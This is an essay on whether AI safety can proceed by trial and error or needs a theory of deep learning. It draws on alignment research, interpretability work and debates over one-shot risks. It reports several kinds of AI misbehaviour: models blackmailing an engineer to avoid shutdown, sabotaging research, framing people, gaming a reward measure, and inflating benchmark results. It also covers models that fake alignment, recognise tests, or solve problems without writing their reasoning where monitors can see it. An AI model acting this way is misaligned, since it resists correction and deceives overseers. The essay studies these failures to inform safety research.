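A developer commenting on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023) describes training that exploited a faulty measure. The developer trained a language model to produce text that a second model would rate "yes" rather than "no". The second model was more likely to answer "yes" if the text already contained that word. The first model became a little more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, and finally wrote nothing but "yes". The problem was obvious by the final stage, but someone who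 stopped training at the first stage might have mistaken the agreeableness for an improvement.

People may also fail to look for the right problem. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and testing it in an engine would not have revealed that it would harm people's brains over decades of use. Wentworth presents this as a case where trial and error failed. It also shows what knowledge of causes can add. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous, and some warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes could slowly harm the public, but companies sold leaded petrol for decades anyway.

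Some failures are better hidden than others, though. Researchers who test a model for months will find faults they would have missed in a week, and better tools for examining its internal computations could reveal more. Premise 4 can therefore hold for some safety problems and fail for others, depending partly on how much time developers allow for testing.

### Networks that match on every test

Suppose a company trains two AI assistants to delete files on request. In every training example, the person typing owns the files. The first assistant learns to obey the owner, and the second learns to obey whoever is typing. Both pass 10,000 tests based on similar conversations. If a stranger then asks them to delete the owner's files, the first refuses and the second deletes them.

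The training data do not determine which of several solutions a network will learn, a problem researchers call underspecification. Solutions that do equally well on the data can behave differently on new inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that these differences come from the networks' internal algorithms, so understanding behaviour in new situations requires studying those algorithms as well as test scores.

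Cholera investigators faced a similar difficulty in 1849. The pattern of deaths fit both Farr's explanation and Snow's, and they could not tell which was right until one water company moved its intake. Likewise, a single test with a stranger at the keyboard would distinguish the two assistants, but only if somebody thought of it.

Some differences would be hard to find even then. Hoogland gives the example of a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims and misbehaves once it is in use. Adding more tests will not expose such a model if it recognises them.

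Safety training may also be less robust than a model's abilities. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research in which people easily undid safety training by training the model further. One proposed explanation is that models get corrected more readily for some mistakes than for others. A model that misunderstands a programming language will soon get an error message, but one that slightly misunderstands what its users value may get no such correction.

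The developer whose model wrote "yes" nevertheless considers neural networks fairly robust. When researchers disable part of a network, for example, later parts often compensate without retraining. This is good evidence that networks tolerate damage, but much weaker evidence that they will behave well in new situations. A network that has learned to obey whoever is typing could compensate for damage and still obey the stranger.

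### Why a simpler solution might win

A learner may even prefer a solution that fits the training data slightly worse than the intended one does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take this result from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can produce the same behavior.

The result concerns Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner considers every possible setting of the weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data better. A solution can gain probability by fitting the data very well, or because a great many similar settings fit almost as well. With n training examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

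n × L + λ × ln n

L is the solution's average loss, and λ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The more the weights can vary without much effect on the loss, the lower λ is.

Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler, flawed one, but a learning coefficient 10 higher. The learner prefers the flawed solution as long as 0.01n is less than 10 ln n, which means

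n / ln n < 10 / 0.01 = 1,000

The two sides are equal at about 9,100 examples:

| Training examples | Penalty for the flawed solution's higher loss (0.01n) | Penalty for the intended solution's complexity (10 ln n) | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Flawed |
| 5,000 | 50 | 85 | Flawed |
| 9,100 | 91 | 91 | About equal |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Intended |

If the flaw raised the loss by only 0.001, the learner would need about 117,000 examples before it preferred the intended solution. A flaw that affects few training examples adds little to the average loss, so rare flaws would tend to last longest. Engineers are also most likely to miss these flaws in tests.

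The result does not apply directly to ordinary training, because gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights instead of considering them all. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and wants researchers to check the theory's predictions on real networks. Liam Carroll and colleagues ran one such experiment. Their small networks first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one with lower loss, as the Bayesian account would suggest.

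In that experiment, though, the simpler solution generalised while the complex one memorised the training problems, so a preference for simplicity can help or harm. It threatens safety only if the intended behaviour is more complex than some shortcut that works on most of the training data. Pepin Lehalleur's group expects this to be common because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. That seems plausible, but the argument is based on what values are like rather than on measurements of trained models.

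### When the first attempt has to work

Seeing a failure is little help if nobody can correct it. Soares argues that people will eventually have to rely on an AI that could do scientific research on its own and use the results to overpower everyone else. He thinks this AI would be in a fundamentally different situation from any it met in training.

He compares this to choosing a dictator. You might first make Bob the pretend dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses the role. But the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is poor evidence of what he would do if he had an army. In principle, a good theory of how the AI thinks would let researchers create a laboratory test that the AI would treat like the real situation. But they would still be trusting a new theory, and its first full test would come when a mistake could be fatal.

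Soares therefore does not promise that a theory would make advanced AI safe. As a warning, he cites Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries but fails for objects moving near the speed of light. Mercury's orbit was one of the few signs of a problem. He suggests using AI for the least demanding task that would make the world safer, since an imperfect theory might be good enough for that, as Newton's is for putting a satellite into orbit.

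Engineers cannot bring a space probe back for repair. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of the Viking 1 Mars lander, which NASA designed to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 NASA sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Developers who plan to correct an AI after releasing it face a similar danger, because a flaw might make the AI resist the correction.

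NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded. The engineers understood the physics and chemistry and had experience of earlier probes, but they had not tested this one for 11 months in zero gravity. The failure is evidence against relying on theory alone, and also against relying on tests.

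Having only one chance is not always alarming. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it's safe, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. He adds that engineers sometimes succeed at difficult projects the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. The worry about AI is that no practice will be similar enough.

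It may also be possible to avoid such a moment. Carlsmith recommends trying to ensure that no single AI could ever defeat everyone else. This could become difficult if people need some powerful AI systems to restrain others, since the systems might cooperate with each other. But success would give people more chances to notice a failure and recover.

Several researchers expect to learn a lot before any irreversible step. Sam Marks, quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond. Yudkowsky does not deny that people can learn from weaker systems. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he accepts that human scientists could solve the safety problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he doubts that they will have that long. Even simple improvements can take decades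 to find. Most researchers used a complicated and fragile operation inside their networks for that long before they adopted the much simpler one of replacing negative values with zero.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people will learn enough in time. Developers could partly test this by using each model's safety test results to predict how the next model will behave, then recording how often they are right. A good record would be encouraging, but it would cover only the ordinary steps between models, not the step to one that could overpower people.

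### Whether people can extrapolate without a theory

Two AI safety researchers debated this question on an online forum. One argued that people need more theory as the stakes rise and the project becomes less familiar, because nobody can extrapolate without it. In this researcher's example, engineers sending a spacecraft to Mars will test its parts on Earth, but they need theory to know what those tests imply about Mars.

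The other researcher replied that people do so constantly. They make sandwiches from new combinations of ingredients, and programmers write new code without proving theorems about it. The researcher had nothing against theory in general but distrusted theoretical guarantees of safety. An engineer might assume that the forces on a bridge will never exceed some limit, prove that the bridge will stand, and then watch it collapse because small, well-timed pushes made it swing further and further. In a complicated environment, an engineer may be unable to prove anything useful without assuming something false.

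Engineers can discover kinds of failure they had not imagined by working through the equations of a theory. Nobody has to think of resonance in advance, for example, because it follows from the ordinary equations for anything that swings. But the equations must include the forces that matter, and the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had left out how a twisting deck changes the force of the wind on it.

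The sceptic also argued that an imperfect method available in time can be better than a perfect one that may arrive too late. Suppose you must say whether 21 coin tosses produced more heads or tails. One machine is easy to build but has a 1 per cent chance of misreading each toss. Another never makes a mistake, but you have only a 50 per cent chance of finishing it in time. The imperfect machine gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time. If you rely on the perfect one, your chance of being right is 75 per cent, because you will have to guess if you don't finish it.

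This is a strong argument for using imperfect safety methods now. But the 97 per cent figure depends on the machine misreading each toss independently. If it worked perfectly in the laboratory and misread every toss outdoors, its laboratory record would not predict its accuracy outdoors. Developers relying on imperfect safety methods similarly need some reason to think the methods will not all fail under the same new conditions.

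Sandwiches and familiar code resemble things people have made many times, and a bad sandwich does little harm. Both researchers could therefore be right about the cases they had in mind. Informal extrapolation works well when a new case is similar to tested ones, and the dispute is about how different advanced AI will be from anything people have tested.

### Anthropic's experiments on blackmail

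Anthropic's work on its Claude models is some of the best evidence that trial and error can improve safety beyond the cases engineers train on. In 2025 the company reported that AI models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in fictional situations in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train it on thousands of similar situations in which an assistant behaved well. This helped surprisingly little:

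| Training examples | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the test | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice examples, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it, whereas in the test the model itself had to act. Even so, training on 3 million tokens of advice improved the model's behaviour on the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of situations like the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour.

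The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements from this kind of training also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

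Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on situations like those in a safety test could reduce its misbehavior on the test without improving its results on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which also did extremely well on the test. Two models can therefore have nearly the same score on a safety test and behave differently elsewhere, as we would expect from underspecification.

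As Wentworth feared, the narrow training also removed the visible symptom but left much of the problem. The researchers found this because they had a second assessment that did not resemble the training examples. Such an assessment becomes less informative as developers use it to choose between methods, since a method may look good partly because it suits that assessment.

The team went beyond blind trial and error by considering three possible causes of the blackmail and running experiments to choose between them. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on ideas about AI from the text it had first learned from. In one experiment, it misbehaved much more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Rahimi and Recht had asked for this kind of experiment, and it helped even though nobody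 had a general theory of how the model worked.

The results give good reason to expect further progress from experiments. But they come mainly from small and medium-sized models at one company, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

### Building a safe AI and knowing that it is safe

Developers might build a safe AI by trial and error and still be unable to show that it is safe. Similarly, many medieval cathedrals had a large margin of safety that their builders could not calculate. A good design is enough to keep a building standing, but people deciding whether to stand under it also need a reason to trust it.

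Kutasov's team made Claude much safer, but said its audits could not rule out situations in which the model would take catastrophic action. The team also wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. As long as that is true, developers can reasonably rely on tests and careful monitoring. The same tests would be much weaker grounds for trusting an AI that nobody could stop, because developers would also need to know that the results still applied to it.

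A theory could help with safety without predicting everything a model will do. Engineers can use muP, for example, to carry a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one, though they still find the first rate by trial. A comparable theory of safety would identify which test results carry over to a more capable model. Researchers could check it on each new generation of models, and would have more reason to trust it if it correctly predicted some failures as well as successes.

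Developers can also reduce how much they need to know about an AI by limiting what it can do. If a model has no access to money, weapons or its own weights, people need less assurance about how it would behave with them. They still need to know that the limits will hold, which may be easier to check than the model's aims. But checking the limits becomes harder as models get better at finding flaws in software, and companies lose some of the protection whenever they give a model more access to make it more useful.

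## Whether deep learning can have a causal theory, and who would find it

A theory that showed which safety tests carry over to more capable models would be valuable, but nobody has one. Premise 5 of the wait-and-see argument is that any theory people turn out to need will be easier to find later. The premise is wrong if no such theory exists, or if finding it takes longer than people can safely wait.

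### The case for learning mechanics

In April 2026 Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve colleagues published a detailed case that a theory is coming, which they revised in November. Simon and colleagues call the theory learning mechanics, because training moves a network's weights through a space of possible values, much as forces move objects. They want it to start from the equations of training, make numerical predictions and state where it stops working. They have five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

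| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear operations | A weight on a spring |
| Limits that make large networks simpler | Infinite width | The gas law, derived for infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's laws |
| Theories of hyperparameters | muP | The number that predicts turbulence in a pipe |
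| Behaviour that different networks share | Similar internal representations | Magnets and fluids that change state in similar ways |

A very simple network shows what an exact solution can offer. Suppose the network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and has to learn to multiply by s overall. The input is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at the same small value. If the steps are tiny, the product of the two weights, u, changes at the rate

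du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The product hardly changes while u is small, then rises quickly. It reaches half of s at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

where u₀ is its starting value. If u₀ is 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 takes 1.3 units of time and a pattern of strength 1 takes 3.5. With only one weight, the equation is du/dt = s − u, and the network gets halfway to either pattern in 0.7 units. Adding a layer therefore makes the network learn strong patterns before weak ones.

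Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved a much more general version in 2014. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The solution is a small causal theory because it predicts the effect of removing a layer.

Networks of different designs can also end up alike. When researchers gave the same random noise to two image generators of different designs, the generators produced nearly identical pictures. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of vision models. If such similarities are widespread, a theory of one network should apply to many others. But Simon's group also cites recent work in which the resemblance depended heavily on how researchers measured it.

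Simon and Kunin explained in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, how they chose their evidence. The five headings began at a retreat as advice for young researchers, and Kunin said the list leaves out other approaches. The headings therefore describe methods that the group already found promising. These methods are good evidence that parts of a theory exist, but weaker evidence that the parts will fit together. Simon and colleagues accept that nobody has a unified account of even simplified networks once the nonlinear operations are put back.

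The group also lists ten open questions that it expects a theory to answer within a decade. For example, a theory should predict scaling exponents before anyone trains the models, and explain why some optimisers work better than others. Another question is whether many theorists are right that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, as a weather forecast calculated on a grid approximates continuous air. If they are, a finite size saves computation but otherwise tends to make the network worse. A benefit of finite size that engineers cannot get in any other way would refute this view.

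### Physics, biology and psychology

Critics object that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, and that equations for its weights are too fine-grained to capture it. For example, nobody could have predicted from the equations of gradient descent that a model would blackmail an engineer.

Simon's group replies that deep learning needs study at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology because it looks for working parts inside a trained network. They compare the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology.

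Researchers could study the AI assistant that obeys whoever is typing instead of its owner in three ways. Someone studying its psychology would have strangers give it instructions and record what it does. Someone studying its biology would look for the internal signal that identifies who is in charge, then alter the signal to see whether the behaviour changes. Someone studying its physics would ask why training produced that signal, and whether a larger network would have learned a different one.

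This answer defends learning mechanics against the objection, but it implies that the programme could succeed completely and still leave developers unable to tell whom a particular assistant obeys.

Simon told Imbue that explaining cognition from quantum physics alone is very difficult, but explaining why neurons fire is impossible without atomic physics. That may overstate how much a science depends on the level below it. Snow worked out how cholera spread without knowing what the germ was made of. Interpretability researchers might likewise find the causes of some behaviours before anyone has a physics of training.

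### Decades of effort and the role of data

Simon's group argues that a good theory of neural networks could still be found, even though researchers have been looking for one since the middle of the last century. Its reasons are that the systems most worth explaining are recent, that physicists, neuroscientists and others have joined the search, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Simon also told Imbue that large models were harder to study before engineers settled on reproducible ways of training them.

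These are good reasons not to give up. They also lend some support to premise 5, because they imply that a theorist in 2006 would have learned more by waiting for better networks to study.

Other critics think theorists are studying the wrong thing, and should look for the explanation in the data. Suppose a learner has seen the correct label, cat or dog, for seven of eight pictures. If every possible way of labelling the eight were equally likely, the last would be a dog half the time whatever the other labels were, so no method could predict it better than a coin toss. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Networks do succeed on photographs and text, so these must have some structure that makes them learnable. The experiment with random labels also supports this view, since the same network generalised well when trained on the correct labels and not at all when trained on random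 ones.

But the data cannot be the whole explanation, because a program that stored every labelled photograph and searched for exact matches would have the same data and could not classify new pictures. Simon's group therefore wants a theory of both the structure in data and how networks learn it. Some of that structure is already familiar. In most languages, for example, the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the most common, and the third roughly a third as often. Cagnetta's group used the statistics of text to predict a scaling exponent. The objection seems a good guide to what theorists should measure next, rather than a reason to stop.

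Boaz Barak strongly suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* compares fitting a statistical model with teaching mathematics to a student. A statistician may get worse results after adding irrelevant measurements or mixing data from different sources, but a student usually benefits from more varied exercises and may suddenly grasp a concept. Barak thinks large networks are more like the student, even though their training code looks like statistics. Meta's engineers switched optimisers partway through training one large model, much as a teacher might try a new approach. Barak concludes that different aspects of deep learning need different kinds of explanation.

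Barak disagrees with Simon's group less than this suggests, because the group does not want a theory of everything either. It compares such a theory to a map as large as the world. They still disagree about whether the partial theories will connect, as Newton connected falling objects with orbits. Even if the theories never connect, engineers could use each one where it applies. But they would have to watch for effects that no theory covered, like the wind's action on the twisting deck at Tacoma Narrows.

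### Explaining a network after training

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott raise a related doubt about mechanistic interpretability. They argue that years of effort have produced little of practical use, and that it may be impossible to compress a huge network into an explanation a person could grasp. A network with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. The text of a 300-page book takes up about 600 kilobytes, so a book-length explanation would be more than three million times smaller than the network.

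Some very complicated things do have short explanations. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but we can predict how it responds to heating or squeezing from its pressure, volume and temperature. The gas law ignores individual molecules, which partly supports Hendrycks's preference for working from the top down. But the law works because the molecules are nearly interchangeable, whereas the weights that store a network's knowledge of French history are not interchangeable with those that store its knowledge of chemistry.

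Recent work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more encouraging. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises two of the company's posts on neurons, the individual units of a network. Most neurons responded in one kind of context for one reason, and automatically written descriptions helped predict when they would respond. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of the neurons' responses raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent.

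That increase matters more than it appears to. In the earlier scaling-law example, a 2.6 per cent difference separated a well-proportioned model from a much smaller one that used the same amount of computation. The weak responses may therefore account for part of a network's performance. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' private models.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

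Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete explanation of neural networks, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how the components interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, because a complete explanation has proved difficult while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable.

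The need for such tools has also grown. Developers catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing it down. AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool of this kind. One copy of a model turns a list of internal numbers into an English description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped researchers find cases where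 the model had recognised a test without saying so.

This training directly rewards only descriptions that the second copy can use, and these need not be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The bacterial count at Altona had an advantage over these tools because engineers knew from germ theory what they were counting and why it mattered.

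Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A team that expects dangerous models soon has good reason to prefer an imperfect monitor now to a full explanation in twenty years, so neither decision shows that a full explanation is impossible.

The decisions do weaken premise 5, though. If theory gets easier to find because people keep working on it, then two teams with access to some of the most capable models turning to more immediate problems is a bad sign. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, so it has not abandoned explanation altogether.

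### Whether AI could find the theory

Perhaps AI will find the theory instead. AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discusses AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

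The next day OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of how fast computers can multiply very large tables of numbers. Many researchers had expected a different answer, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

Some problems in learning mechanics are similar. For example, the existing proof that the best learning rate converges under muP covers only linear networks, and an AI might be able to extend it. Researchers could also test an AI's prediction of a scaling exponent by training models. Premise 5 is very plausible for problems like these.

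But people had stated VP ≠ VNP precisely long before an AI proved it. In deep learning theory, much of the difficulty is finding the right problem to state. For instance, researchers often talk about the features a network learns but have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment closer to open-ended research. Epoch AI gave 3,000 processor-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently published a successful method, in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes, but neither AI had seen it. Claude Fable 5 found nothing useful. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent once Epoch AI allowed for slower training and excluded gains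 that came from breaking the task's rules.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. If such runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average, even though the method is no better. Their reasoning shows they recognised that this would inflate their scores. Newer models that apparently knew the human method could not match its results either, so they had trouble carrying out an idea even when they did not have to come up with it.

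This was one task, and companies have since released stronger models. Owen and Bye also think recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. But the exaggeration is a serious problem for anyone hoping to leave theory to AI, because people would have to check every result.

Evidence from published papers is harder to interpret. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system that chose a question, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop. The workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions, so passing that round is weak evidence that the paper was useful. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a British government guide to how AI helps build AI, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

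### A theory that people cannot follow

Suppose AI produced a theory of deep learning that was too long or too strange for anyone to understand. Engineers could still use it. They could calculate a learning rate from the theory, train a model and see whether that rate worked. Each success would give them more reason to trust the next calculation, and a failure would only waste some computation.

People who oversee AI need more than this, because they would rely on the theory in situations that nobody can safely test. Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, could at least assure them that the theory's proofs are correct. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with Lean versions, so people can trust the result without following every step.

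But a checker establishes only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to judge whether the theorem's definition of harm covers the actions people fear, and whether the assumptions are true of the real network. Suppose a computer had checked a proof that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could withstand a constant sideways push as strong as the wind's. The proof would have been correct, but the bridge would still have fallen, because the wind made its deck twist.

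Overseers would therefore not need to understand the proof, as long as they understood what it proved and what it assumed. If they could not grasp the theory's main concepts, they would have to trust the AI that wrote it, which might be the system they wanted to check. Simon's group similarly argues that people need a theory they can read unless they are willing to let AI systems police themselves. The group also expects breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, not from AI alone, though that has been harder to assume since November's proofs.

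### How much waiting costs

In other fields, theory sometimes took more than a century to arrive, as it did for steam engines and scurvy. AI could greatly shorten such delays, but it could also speed up the development of more powerful models.

Suppose nobody works on theory for three years, and then AI makes research much faster. The lost work takes three years divided by the speed-up in theory to make good. In the meantime, models keep improving at their own new rate:

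| Speed-up in theory | Speed-up in making models more capable | Delay to the theory | Extra progress in models, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 0.3 years | 3 |
| 2 times | 10 times | 1.5 years | 15 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.3 years | 0.6 |

If AI speeds up both kinds of research tenfold, the theory arrives less than four months late, but models improve as much in those months as they would in three years at today's pace. The delay matters little only if theory speeds up much more than model development. So far the reverse seems more likely, because AI has improved fastest on tasks with quick, reliable scores.

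The acceleration may also continue. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further. The AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to assess risks and develop protections.

The calculation leaves out one good reason to wait. Engineers may change the design of networks and make early theories less useful. For instance, a new component in the attention mechanism seems to have made muP less necessary in some models. This risk is greater for a detailed explanation of one network than for a general theory of training.

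People can probably leave many well-defined proofs until AI can produce them with little effort. Deciding what a theory of safety should measure is riskier to postpone, because AI has not yet shown that it can do this well, and people will need the answer to judge any theory that AI produces.
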